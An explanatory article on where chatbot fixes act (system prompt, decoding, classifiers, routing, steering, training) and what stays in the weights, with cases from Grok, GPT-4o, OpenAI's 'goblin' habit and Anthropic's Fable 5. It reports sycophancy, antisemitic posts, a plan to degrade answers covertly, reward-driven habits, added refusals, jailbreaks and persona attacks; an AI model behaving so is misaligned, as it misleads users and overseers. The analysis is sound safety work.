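# What chatbot fixes change and what they leave in the model

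## Where in a chatbot can a fix be made?

A chatbot is an online service that answers typed messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text how to continue a passage piece by piece. OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic are among the companies that build chatbots. Sometimes a chatbot misbehaves after release by flattering people, insulting them, or giving out instructions that its operator meant it to refuse. The operator then has to repair it, often in a hurry. Some repairs change the model itself, but most change another part of the product.

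People easily confuse a chatbot's model with the product built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Programmers can call the bare model without these additions and without an operator's instructions, detectors or limits, while ordinary users use the wrapped product.

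The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, first over a large, varied collection of text (pre-training) and later over smaller sets of examples and ratings that show the behaviour the developer wants (fine-tuning). Ordinary use of the finished model doesn't change the weights, even when a user argues with the chatbot at length or an operator gives it stricter instructions.

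An operator has seven main remedies:

- rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation, usually out of the user's sight
- change how the model generates its replies
- add classifiers, separate detectors that judge messages or replies
- send some conversations to another model
- restrict the product, for instance by capping the length of a conversation
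- train the model further
- return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update made its model GPT-4o fawn over users

### The path of one message

Suppose a chatbot tends to praise every plan, and a user asks it whether to put her savings into her cousin's restaurant. Services vary by operator, but her message will typically pass through eight stages.

The first stage is the product rules, which set how long a message may be, how many turns a conversation may have, and which features a user can access. Restricting the product means changing these rules. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* advises companies that build on OpenAI's models to take measures such as limiting the length of inputs and outputs, restricting automatic posting to social media, and having a way to block people who misuse the service.

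The message next goes through an input check, where a classifier estimates whether it falls into a forbidden category. Her question contains nothing that a detector for weapons or hacking would flag, so it passes. A router then chooses which model answers. The input check and the router often work together, because the classifier's verdict can trigger a fallback, a switch to another and usually less capable model. A fix that sends conversations to a different model is made at the router. A rollback also changes which model answers, but it does so for everyone at once.

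The software now assembles the context, which is all the text the model will process before it responds: the system prompt, the earlier turns, any documents the service has looked up, and the new message. In its explanation of how its coding agent Codex works, OpenAI says this text is converted into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. It adds that the prompt grows with the conversation, up to a maximum called the context window, which has to hold both the input and the output. A rewritten system prompt takes effect at this stage, as does a cap on conversation length, which limits how many earlier turns the context can contain.

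The model then processes the tokens layer by layer. This calculation produces a huge number of temporary values, called activations, which depend on both the context and the weights. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. Further training affects this stage by changing the weights. Steering also affects it, but the operator's software changes the activations during the calculation and leaves the stored weights as they are.

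Decoding is the procedure that picks one token from those probabilities. The software adds the token to the text and the model computes again, until the reply is complete. An operator can change how tokens are picked. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness in AI and AI safety, lists tools that enforce constraints during decoding. One of them, Guidance AI, can restrict the output to a fixed pattern, a set of options or a formal grammar.

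An output check comes next, in which a classifier judges the finished reply or the part written so far. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) describe the prompt before it reaches the model and the output after generation as the two natural points for a filter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the model's internal computations and its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer, as places an operator can monitor for problems.

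The last stage is display, when the user sees the reply, part of it, or text that someone at the company wrote in advance. Microsoft's guidance recommends prewritten answers for certain questions, such as "who/what are you?", which a model might otherwise answer as if it were something like a person.

How many applications a fix affects depends on where it is made. Microsoft points out that the model and the safety filters are usually part of a platform that many applications share, while the system prompt and the user interface belong to one application. Rewriting a shopping assistant's system prompt, for example, doesn't change a homework tutor that runs on the same model.

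### The reply as a sample

A short formula makes the differences between the remedies easier to keep apart. As *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) sets out in its formal statement of the problem, a language model defines a probability distribution over the next token given the tokens so far, and a reply comes from sampling that distribution again and again. In plain notation, the reply is a sample from

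p(reply | context; weights)

The expression stands for the probability of a particular reply, given a particular context, for a model with particular weights. The context changes with every message. The weights stay the same from one message to the next until somebody trains the model or swaps it for another. For a reply of several tokens, the probability is a product:

p(reply | context; weights) = p(token 1 | context; weights) × p(token 2 | context, token 1; weights) × …

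Each token depends on the text before it, including the tokens already picked for the reply, so a small change at the start of a reply can affect it all the way to the end.

A new system prompt changes only the context in the formula. The model computes different probabilities because its input text is different.

A change of decoding leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes how the software samples from them. Suppose that after "Your plan is" the model gives "brilliant" a probability of 0.5, "risky" 0.3 and "unusual" 0.2. If the operator forbids "brilliant", the software removes it and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.5, which makes them 0.6 and 0.4. The model still gives "brilliant" a probability of 0.5. Steering changes the probabilities themselves, without changing the context or the weights, by intervening partway through the model's calculation.

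Classifiers change what the user sees. An output classifier discards a response the model has already generated, and an input classifier can stop the model from generating one. Routing sends a single message or conversation to another model and leaves the first model unchanged. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights or adds a small set of newly trained ones. Rolling back the model restores an older set of weights.

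An example with invented figures shows why it matters where a fix is made. Suppose the bare model flatters the user in 20 of every 100 replies to questions like the one about the restaurant. An output classifier that catches 15 of those 20 leaves users seeing 5. A better system prompt, routing questions about money to a more sober model, or fine-tuning might also bring the number down to 5. Someone testing only the product would then get the same result for all four fixes. If they called the original model directly, without the system prompt, classifier or router, the figure would return to 20 in the first three cases. After fine-tuning it might stay at 5, but only if the effect of the training carries over to a context without the usual system prompt.

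### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic provided an unusually clear example on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the release, describes them as two configurations of one new model. Fable 5 has the same underlying weights as Mythos 5, plus additional safeguards against misuse. A footnote to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives the safeguards as the reason for the two names. Press coverage such as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) gave the same account, but that account rests on Anthropic's word, because the weights are not public and outsiders cannot compare them.

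The added safeguards are mainly classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model's abilities into a competing model, and building frontier AI systems. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The test results fit the formula. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 when no classifier triggers, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when one does. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, which define the same probabilities in both products, but a Fable user whose request is flagged doesn't receive a sample from them.

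One of these safeguards moved from one layer to another within days. At launch, the plan was for Fable 5 to become less useful on requests about building frontier AI, without notice to users. The card's examples of possible methods were prompt modification, which changes the context; steering vectors, which change the activations; and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights instead of the whole model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers and researchers objected sharply, and Anthropic switched to a visible refusal or a handover to the weaker model. The card's changelog records the new arrangement on 11 June. If Anthropic had used fine-tuning, the statement that both products run on the same weights would have needed an exception for those requests.

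### Two meanings of "unchanged"

When a company fixes its chatbot and a critic objects that the model is unchanged, the critic may mean that its weights have not changed, or that its behavioural tendency has not. Behavioural tendency is how likely the model is to act in a given way across contexts, including untested ones. Unchanged weights imply an unchanged tendency, but the tendency can also stay the same when the weights change.

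Bare models with identical weights have identical tendencies, because their probabilities depend only on the weights and the context. Anthropic relied on this when it found that Mythos 5 rarely deceives people or goes along with misuse, and concluded that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is sound for the model, but it doesn't establish what users of Fable 5 will see, because the safeguards change that.

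A tendency can therefore disappear from a chatbot's responses while the weights stay unchanged. In the system card, Anthropic reports that tests found some regressions in how the new model responds when users talk about suicide and self-harm. It writes that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site, largely dealt with these issues, and that it is working on them in training for future releases. Until such a release, the tendency remains in the weights and the improvement depends on the system prompt, so a developer who builds on the model with a different system prompt has no reason to expect the same protection.

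Changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a change in its tendencies. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, which changes the weights. Yet researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that chatbots were more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. The training had worked in the contexts it covered, but less well elsewhere.

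Research on "unlearning", training meant to strip a model of a dangerous ability, supports the same conclusion. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes studies in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid such training. So few examples are unlikely to have taught the ability from scratch. More plausibly, much of it had survived the unlearning. This is evidence about what a model can do rather than what it tends to do, but it shows that a change in the weights is little proof that a fix has removed what it targeted.

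### Bypass and reversal

A fix can fail in two ways that call for different defences. A user can get round it while it is still in place, which is a bypass, or somebody can remove it, which is a reversal.

Bypasses of safety measures are called jailbreaks. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness that lets a user interact with a model as if its safeguards were absent. The classifier is still running, but it has failed to catch the request. Better engineering can make this harder, but perhaps only up to a point. Ball and colleagues prove that for some language models no efficient input filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. They prove only that such models exist, so the result doesn't establish how many real chatbots are among them.

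Reversing a fix requires control over the layer where it sits. For a system prompt or a classifier, the operator usually has that control and may only need to change some settings. With Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for its partners without having to retrain anything. It also announced a programme for biologists that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards from Fable 5 but leaves the cybersecurity ones on. A fix can therefore be hard to bypass but easy for the operator to reverse. Anthropic can switch off Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards for anyone it chooses, even though it judges that breaking them is extremely difficult, though not impossible.

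A fix in the weights is often easier to bypass than to reverse. An unfamiliar phrasing may bypass it, but reversing it takes further training, which requires the weights or a service that allows fine-tuning. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download a copy and train out the refusals or leave out the filters that came with it. These developers cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a repaired version, whereas a company that keeps its weights on its own servers can roll out a fix to every user at once.

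## What does a new system prompt change, and what resists it?

Changing the system prompt is usually the quickest fix an operator can make, because it needs no training run and can take effect with the next conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt while it was still preparing to roll back the flattering version of GPT-4o. A new prompt doesn't change the model's weights, which determine how strongly the model responds to it.

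### How an instruction changes a reply

A system prompt is part of the text the model processes. Suppose the operator of the chatbot that praised every plan adds the line "Name the main risk before you comment on a user's plan." The model calculates each new token from all the earlier ones, using a mechanism called attention to decide how much weight to give each of them at every step. The instruction can therefore affect every word of the reply. To use invented figures, the probability of "brilliant" after "Your plan is" might fall from 0.5 to 0.1, while that of "risky" rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Unlike a ban during decoding, the instruction makes "brilliant" unlikely but still possible.

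A model that has only been pre-trained might not follow an instruction. It has learned to continue text, and one plausible continuation of an instruction is another instruction. Developers therefore fine-tune models on examples in which the reply follows the instruction.

Developers also have to teach the model whose instructions take priority. The context mixes text from the operator, text from the user and often other people's web pages or social media posts that the service has looked up. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has to learn from training to give the parts different weight. Developers train it on conversations in which the operator's instruction conflicts with the user's message, and they reward replies that follow the operator. Without this ranking, a user could cancel a safety instruction just by asking the model to disregard it. But the ranking is a learned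 tendency that no separate software enforces, and it can fail in conversations unlike those in training.

Long conversations can make it harder for a system prompt to control the model's replies. A 2,000-token prompt makes up half of a 4,000-token context but only a twentieth of a 40,000-token one. Its influence needn't shrink in proportion, because attention can concentrate on a few important tokens. But the longer context contains much more text that can affect the reply, and some of it conflicts with the prompt. That text includes the model's own earlier replies, so if the model has already departed from the prompt once, later replies may follow that example.

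Longer conversations also give a model more chances to fail. If a model replies appropriately on 95% of turns, and the turns are independent, it will get through ten turns without a lapse in about 60% of conversations (0.95^10). If the rate per turn rises to 99.6%, it will do so in about 96%. A prompt that makes each reply only slightly safer can therefore make a large difference over a whole conversation, and a single-message test would miss most of that difference.

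### Old instructions, live for 16 hours

An incident at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed in July 2025 how much a few lines of context can change a chatbot's behavior. On 8 July its chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that a code update late the previous evening had brought deprecated instructions back into use (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

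To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see what changed. It blamed three passages: a description of Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, an instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, the instruction to match tone and context led Grok to give more weight to earlier posts in the thread than to responding responsibly. Grok should have treated those posts only as material to respond to, but because an operator instruction endorsed their tone, they came to guide its replies.

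xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. Its account blames the instructions, and nothing in it suggests that the weights changed between 7 and 8 July. But the instructions didn't mention Hitler. They asked for blunt, engaging replies that matched the mood of the thread, and a different model might have followed them without praising him. The lines made such replies more likely, but only because the weights already allowed for them. Removing the lines would have stopped the posts without making the model any less susceptible to similar instructions. Outsiders can't check this, since they have only xAI's word for what it changed.

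### The same model with and without its prompt

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more controlled comparison. Anthropic's policy experts specified a fictional user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model played that user in a conversation of several turns with the model being tested. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, according to a rubric for the subject.

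Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on conversations about suicide and self-harm without a system prompt or the finished product's safeguards, and it passed 54% of the time (±14 percentage points). Fable 5 has the same weights but was tested with its classifiers and its fallback to another model switched on. It passed 58% of the time (±14) through the API, which programmers use, without a system prompt, and 96% of the time (±6) in the claude.ai setting with a near-final version of that site's system prompt.

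The first two intervals, 40 to 68 and 44 to 72, overlap almost completely, so the result is no evidence that the classifiers helped. This is unsurprising, since Anthropic built them mainly for other subjects. With the prompt, the interval begins at 90, and the share of conversations that failed fell from 42% to 4% with no change to the weights.

The low score without a system prompt also shows that a model can look almost flawless on single messages and still fail often in conversation. Through the API, Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 99.34% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that posed a potential risk. If every turn of a ten-turn conversation were that safe, about 94% of conversations would pass, far more than the 58% that did. The gap doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because the two tests use different standards and the simulated user in the longer one had tactics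 to follow.

The 96% warrants caution. Its wide margins suggest only about 50 conversations per condition, if they are ordinary 95% intervals. The users were simulated, and Anthropic wrote both the rubric and the prompt. Before release, it revised the prompt to address each fault its experts had found. If those faults came from the same scenarios that produced the score, the 96% partly measures how well Anthropic fitted the prompt to its own test. Real users in distress may say things that neither the prompt nor the test covers.

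Classifiers may also have affected the comparison for Fable 5, because Anthropic notes that their settings vary between its products. For its September 2026 card on Fable 5.1, Anthropic avoided this problem by running the harmlessness tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The pass rate on suicide and self-harm was 60% (±14) without the claude.ai prompt and 94% (±7) with it, a difference that classifiers can't explain.

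The two cards together give the following pass rates for multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with its prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (±9) | 82% (±8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (±10) | 85% (±7) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (±14) | not available there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (±14) | 96% (±6) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
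| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

The figures for Fable 5 are from June. Its claude.ai score in the September card is 100%, and Anthropic attributes such shifts in older models' results to routine updates of its tests.

The improvement varies widely between models. Sonnet 4.6 gained 8 points, which is within the margins of error, while Fable 5 gained 38. Sonnet 4.6 has the highest score without a prompt and the lowest with one. Some of the intervals overlap, so the exact order is uncertain, but a model's score without a prompt is a poor guide to its score with one. A developer can't assume that a prompt will help one model as much as it helped another.

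### Where the prompt had less effect, and what it cost

The new prompt reduced some of the faults that Anthropic's experts found in how Mythos 5 handled these conversations more than others. The model often suggested substitute behaviours for self-harm, advice that clinicians dispute. It also introduced diagnostic labels, such as depression, that the user hadn't mentioned. Anthropic reports that the revised prompt made both less frequent. The prompt only partly reduced replies that validated a user's avoidance of professional help. It had even less effect on replies that validated self-harm as an effective way of coping, and Anthropic wrote that it would consider addressing those in training.

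The difference probably arises because some faults are easier to name than others. Suggesting a substitute is a recognisable act that an instruction can rule out, but validation is often a matter of phrasing. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that validation typically meant acknowledging that self-harm can bring relief, in a reply that also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. Developers train chatbots to acknowledge what people in distress tell them, so an instruction against this kind of validation has to separate two things the model normally does together. Anthropic added wording to steer Fable 5.1 away from describing self-harm as effective, even when the user says it is, but this helped only partly.

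A prompt works much better when the model only needs a new fact. NEDA, an American eating disorder charity, has discontinued its helpline, but Anthropic warns that its model may still mention the number when there is no system prompt. The claude.ai prompt includes an instruction to refer people to a different organisation's helpline. A prompt is a sensible fix here because helplines change more often than companies train models, and one line of text is enough to correct the mistake.

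Extra caution also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. In the June tests, which covered 16 policy areas and seven languages, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects without a system prompt and 0.49% with the claude.ai prompt. With the same prompt, the share of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 96.94% to 98.51%.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the requests are harmful. Among 100,000 messages on sensitive subjects, of which 1,000 are harmful, the prompt would prevent about 16 harmful replies and add about 475 unnecessary refusals at Fable 5's rates. A refusal usually harms a user much less than a dangerous answer does, so the prompt may well be worth using, but most of the people affected by the added refusals have done nothing wrong. Fable 5.1 did better on both counts in September. With the prompt, its rate of harmless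 responses to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from zero to 0.34%.

The older Sonnet 4.6 did worse with the claude.ai system prompt in multi-turn tests on child safety. It behaved appropriately in 92% of conversations (±3) without a system prompt and in 85% (±4) with it. Fable 5 improved on the same test, from 88% (±5) to 96% (±3). The drop for Sonnet 4.6 is larger than the combined margin of error, though in a card with this many comparisons a few such differences will occur by chance. Anthropic doesn't explain it when discussing the results. A model processes all the instructions in a system prompt together, so a line that improves one kind of conversation could make another worse. To detect this, an operator would have to rerun the other tests after every edit.

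The prompt made no measurable difference on some subjects. Fable 5.1 passed 90% (±5) of multi-turn conversations about elections without the prompt and 88% (±6) with it.

The high scores on claude.ai suggest that the prompt kept working throughout the conversations Anthropic tested, but Anthropic doesn't report the results turn by turn, so these tests don't establish how quickly a prompt's influence fades. Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model underlying Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation, and that the default prompt only partly corrected this. Anthropic lists sustaining a safety judgment through a long conversation as an area for improvement.

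### Prompt first, training later

Companies often describe a prompt edit as a temporary measure until they can repair the model. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is an example. Users noticed that it often looked up Elon Musk's posts when they asked for its view on a contentious subject. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts when asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict. When asked whom "one" should support rather than whom "you" support, it gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources.

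Grok 4's system prompt did not tell it to consult Musk, and it instructed the model to find sources representing all parties on contentious topics. According to xAI's explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The behaviour came from what the model had learned, and the instruction to represent all parties did not prevent it.

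xAI responded with a more specific instruction, which told Grok 4 that its answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. It said that this dealt with the issue. A second edit dealt with questions about Grok's own identity. Asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme left over from the earlier incident, so xAI told it not to trust outside sources about itself.

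xAI wrote in its updated prompt, which The Decoder quotes, that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". These July 2025 accounts don't show whether that fix followed. The public chatbot's later behaviour wouldn't show it either while the instruction stayed in place. A tester would have to remove the instruction and ask the questions again.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a fuller account of a prompt used in this way, in a case with much lower stakes. It describes how OpenAI's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy had its own system prompt, and OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt the style. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions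 of goblins.

During that training, a reward meant to encourage the nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Some of the model's outputs then went into later training data, which reinforced the habit.

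After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, the creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. They became more common again in GPT-5.5, which never had the personality. Removing the personality's system prompt reduced the habit in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but training had already spread it to contexts without that prompt.

OpenAI addressed the underlying cause by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, as a stopgap. The instruction, which Willison copied from the published file, forbids talk of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI also gave users a command that starts Codex without the ban, apparently expecting the habit to reappear.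 The changes to training can help only models trained after them, and OpenAI's April 2026 account doesn't include results for such a model.

Anthropic's two cards report results without the prompt before and after a new release, so they allow a more direct check on whether training caught up. On suicide and self-harm, the pass rate without a prompt went from 54% for Mythos 5 to 60% for the model behind Fable 5.1. With margins of 14 points, that is not evidence of improvement, and the gap between the API and claude.ai remained more than 30 points. The newer model was, however, less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm and more likely to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. It still tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping, which the earlier prompt had changed least.

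Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. According to Anthropic, its results on child safety and mental health were comparable to those of Opus 5, which had passed 69% of the suicide and self-harm conversations without a system prompt and 90% with one. Opus 5.5 may have made small gains, but comparable results don't suggest that the gap between those two pass rates had closed.

The same happened with questions about illegal drugs. In June, Anthropic reported that its model gave overly specific guidance on drug use when it was trying to reduce harm. It tightened the claude.ai system prompt and said that training future models to distinguish harm reduction from overly specific guidance was a priority. In September, drug questions accounted for most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 on harmful requests without a system prompt. They were also the main reason Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Opus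 5. Three months is a short time to retrain a model, and some of the training may have begun before June, but the faults that the prompt covered in June were still there in September for anyone using the model without it.

### The case for and against a stopgap

Critics of prompt fixes can cite these results to argue that such fixes hide a fault from one product's users, improve the product's test scores, and reduce the pressure to repair the model. Developers who build on the same model have to write similar instructions themselves, as Anthropic urges them to.

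But an operator with a harmful chatbot can't wait months for a new model. In July 2025, xAI acknowledged the problem with Grok 4 and had new instructions in place within days of the first reports. Anthropic's results suggest that a stopgap like this can prevent most of the failures in some of the most sensitive conversations a chatbot has, which is far better for users than leaving the chatbot unchanged until a new model is ready.

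A change to a published prompt is also easier to read than a change to published weights. Because xAI put its edits on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, Willison could identify the line about Musk and see that the company later strengthened another instruction. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* drew on a file that OpenAI had posted there. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its chat products in an archive that goes back to July 2024. Willison wrote in 2026 that it was the only major AI lab to do so, though xAI had published Grok's the year before. By comparing versions, he could see that between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 Anthropic dropped a passage that had let the model end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. A published instruction shows only what the company asked for, though, and the model may do something else, as Grok 4 did when it searched for Musk's posts.

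An operator can easily withdraw a mistaken instruction from a system prompt, but can just as easily lose a good one or restore a bad one by accident. xAI had already retired the instructions behind Grok's antisemitic posts, but a routine code update brought them back.

A company can reduce that risk by keeping the instruction after the model has improved. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had become less likely to suggest substitutes for self-harm even without a system prompt, but Anthropic kept the instruction against them and reports that it reinforced the improvement.

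## Can a behaviour be fixed while the reply is being generated?

A new system prompt changes the text a model works from. Software can also intervene while the model is generating its reply, either by changing how it picks each token (decoding) or by altering the activations that lead to the token probabilities (steering). Neither method requires training or changes the stored weights. Changes to decoding are good at blocking particular words but poor at stopping the model from expressing the same meaning in other words. Steering can affect meaning, but it tends to change other behaviours as well.

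### From scores to words

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the operator sets. Lowering T widens the gaps between likely and unlikely tokens, and raising it narrows them.

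Suppose only three words can follow "Your plan is": "brilliant" with a score of 2.0, "excellent" with 1.0 and "risky" with 0.5. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76. The probability of "brilliant" is therefore 7.39/11.76, or about 0.63. The table shows the effect of the operator changing one setting at a time.

| Setting | "brilliant" | "excellent" | "risky" | Either word of praise |
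|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Bias of −1 on "brilliant" | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Ban on "brilliant" | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The model's own scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 in every row. Lowering the temperature makes replies more predictable, which helps only if the most likely token is a good one. In this example, it makes the flattery worse. Raising the temperature makes "risky" more likely, along with every other unlikely token, including those that would turn the sentence into nonsense.

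Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. It is good at removing rare blunders, but in this example it removes the only candidate that isn't praise, because the model usually produces flattery. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that top-p and related methods reduce incoherent text but don't reduce repetitive patterns, such as overused phrases, in coherent text.

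A bias adds a number to one token's score before the softmax. A bias of −1 on "brilliant" makes it as likely as "excellent", and a bias of −100 effectively bans it. But after the ban, 62% of replies still praise the plan, mostly because "excellent" replaces "brilliant", so the ban hardly helps a user with a bad plan.

Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, for example by 0.5 for each earlier use. After two uses, the score for "brilliant" would fall from 2.0 to 1.0. This stops a reply from repeating itself, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from praising each new user once, because the count starts again with every conversation.

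An operator can also have the model draft several replies, score them with a separate program, and show only the best. If the model flatters in 20% of its replies to a question, and the drafts are independent, four drafts will all flatter only 0.16% of the time (0.2^4). If it flatters in 95% of its replies, they will all flatter 81% of the time. Extra drafts therefore help much more with occasional faults than with frequent ones, and four drafts take about four times as much computation as one. The result also depends on the scorer. OpenAI's reward for the "Nerdy" style favoured outputs with creature words such as "goblin", and a scorer with the same bias would favour drafts containing those words.

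### Banning a phrase

A ban can also block harmless words, because many words consist of more than one token. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which may split into "cat" and "atonic". To ban it, the software blocks "cat", which also blocks every other word that begins with that token.

In their alternative, the software waits until a whole unwanted phrase has appeared, then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers its probability and picks again. The operator chooses a strength s between 0 and 1, and the new probability is the old one multiplied by 10^(−10s). A strength of 0.1 divides the probability by ten, while a strength of 1 practically rules the phrase out. At lower strengths the model can still use a discouraged word when no other word fits, such as "tapestry" in an essay about tapestries.

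Paech and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, using 1,000 pieces of creative writing per condition. Their sampler removed every listed phrase, even from a list of 8,000, and GPT-5, acting as the judge, rated the writing slightly higher than before. Ordinary token bans on the same list lowered the quality score to 28 out of 100 and made the text repetitive, misspelt and incoherent. However, the sampler's frequent backtracking reduced the amount of text the system could produce in a given time by 69% to 96%.

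A model can keep a habit even after every listed phrase is removed. Earlier research cited by Paech and colleagues found that models can get round a ban with small changes of spelling or closely related word forms. This kind of fix suits a verbal tic better than it suits flattery, because an operator can write down most forms of a tic but not all the ways of telling a user that a bad plan is good. Even so, OpenAI's instruction about goblins also had to name raccoons, pigeons and other creatures.

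### Adding a direction, or setting a limit

Steering acts before the model has computed any scores. At a given layer, the activations for one token are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a direction for a trait such as flattery, researchers collect activations from replies that show the trait and from replies that don't, and subtract one average from the other. The software then adds a multiple of that direction while the model generates its reply:

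h ← h + αv

Here h stands for the activations, v for the direction and α for the strength. A negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction to v. The rest of the model computes from the altered activations, so the scores of "brilliant", "excellent" and other words of praise can all fall without anyone listing them.

Ordinary steering applies the same push to every token, including those in replies that were fine already. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, introduced a more selective method called activation capping, which intervenes only when the activations pass a limit:

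h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, the term ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far the activations h lie along the direction v. The limit is τ. For example, suppose the activations have only two numbers, the direction is (1, 0) and the limit is 2. Capping moves the point (0.5, 3) to (2, 3), because it lies 1.5 short of the limit, but leaves (2.8, 3) unchanged, because it is already beyond the limit. Steering with a strength of 1.5 would move both points, to (2, 3) and (4.3, 3). Despite its name, capping in this form sets a minimum for how far the activations lie along the direction.

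### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues wanted to keep chatbots from slipping out of their usual role as a helpful assistant. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and averaged the activations from replies in which the model was fully in character. They then subtracted that average from the average for the model's ordinary replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie towards one end, and roles such as bard and ghost lie towards the other.

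The models drifted along this axis without anyone trying to make them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user talked about emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. In a separate test on Qwen 3 32B, models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the axis doesn't measure harm directly. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, yet a model playing a demon gave more harmful replies.

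Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a harmful persona. They set the limit at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, roughly where an average assistant reply lies. They applied it at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%.

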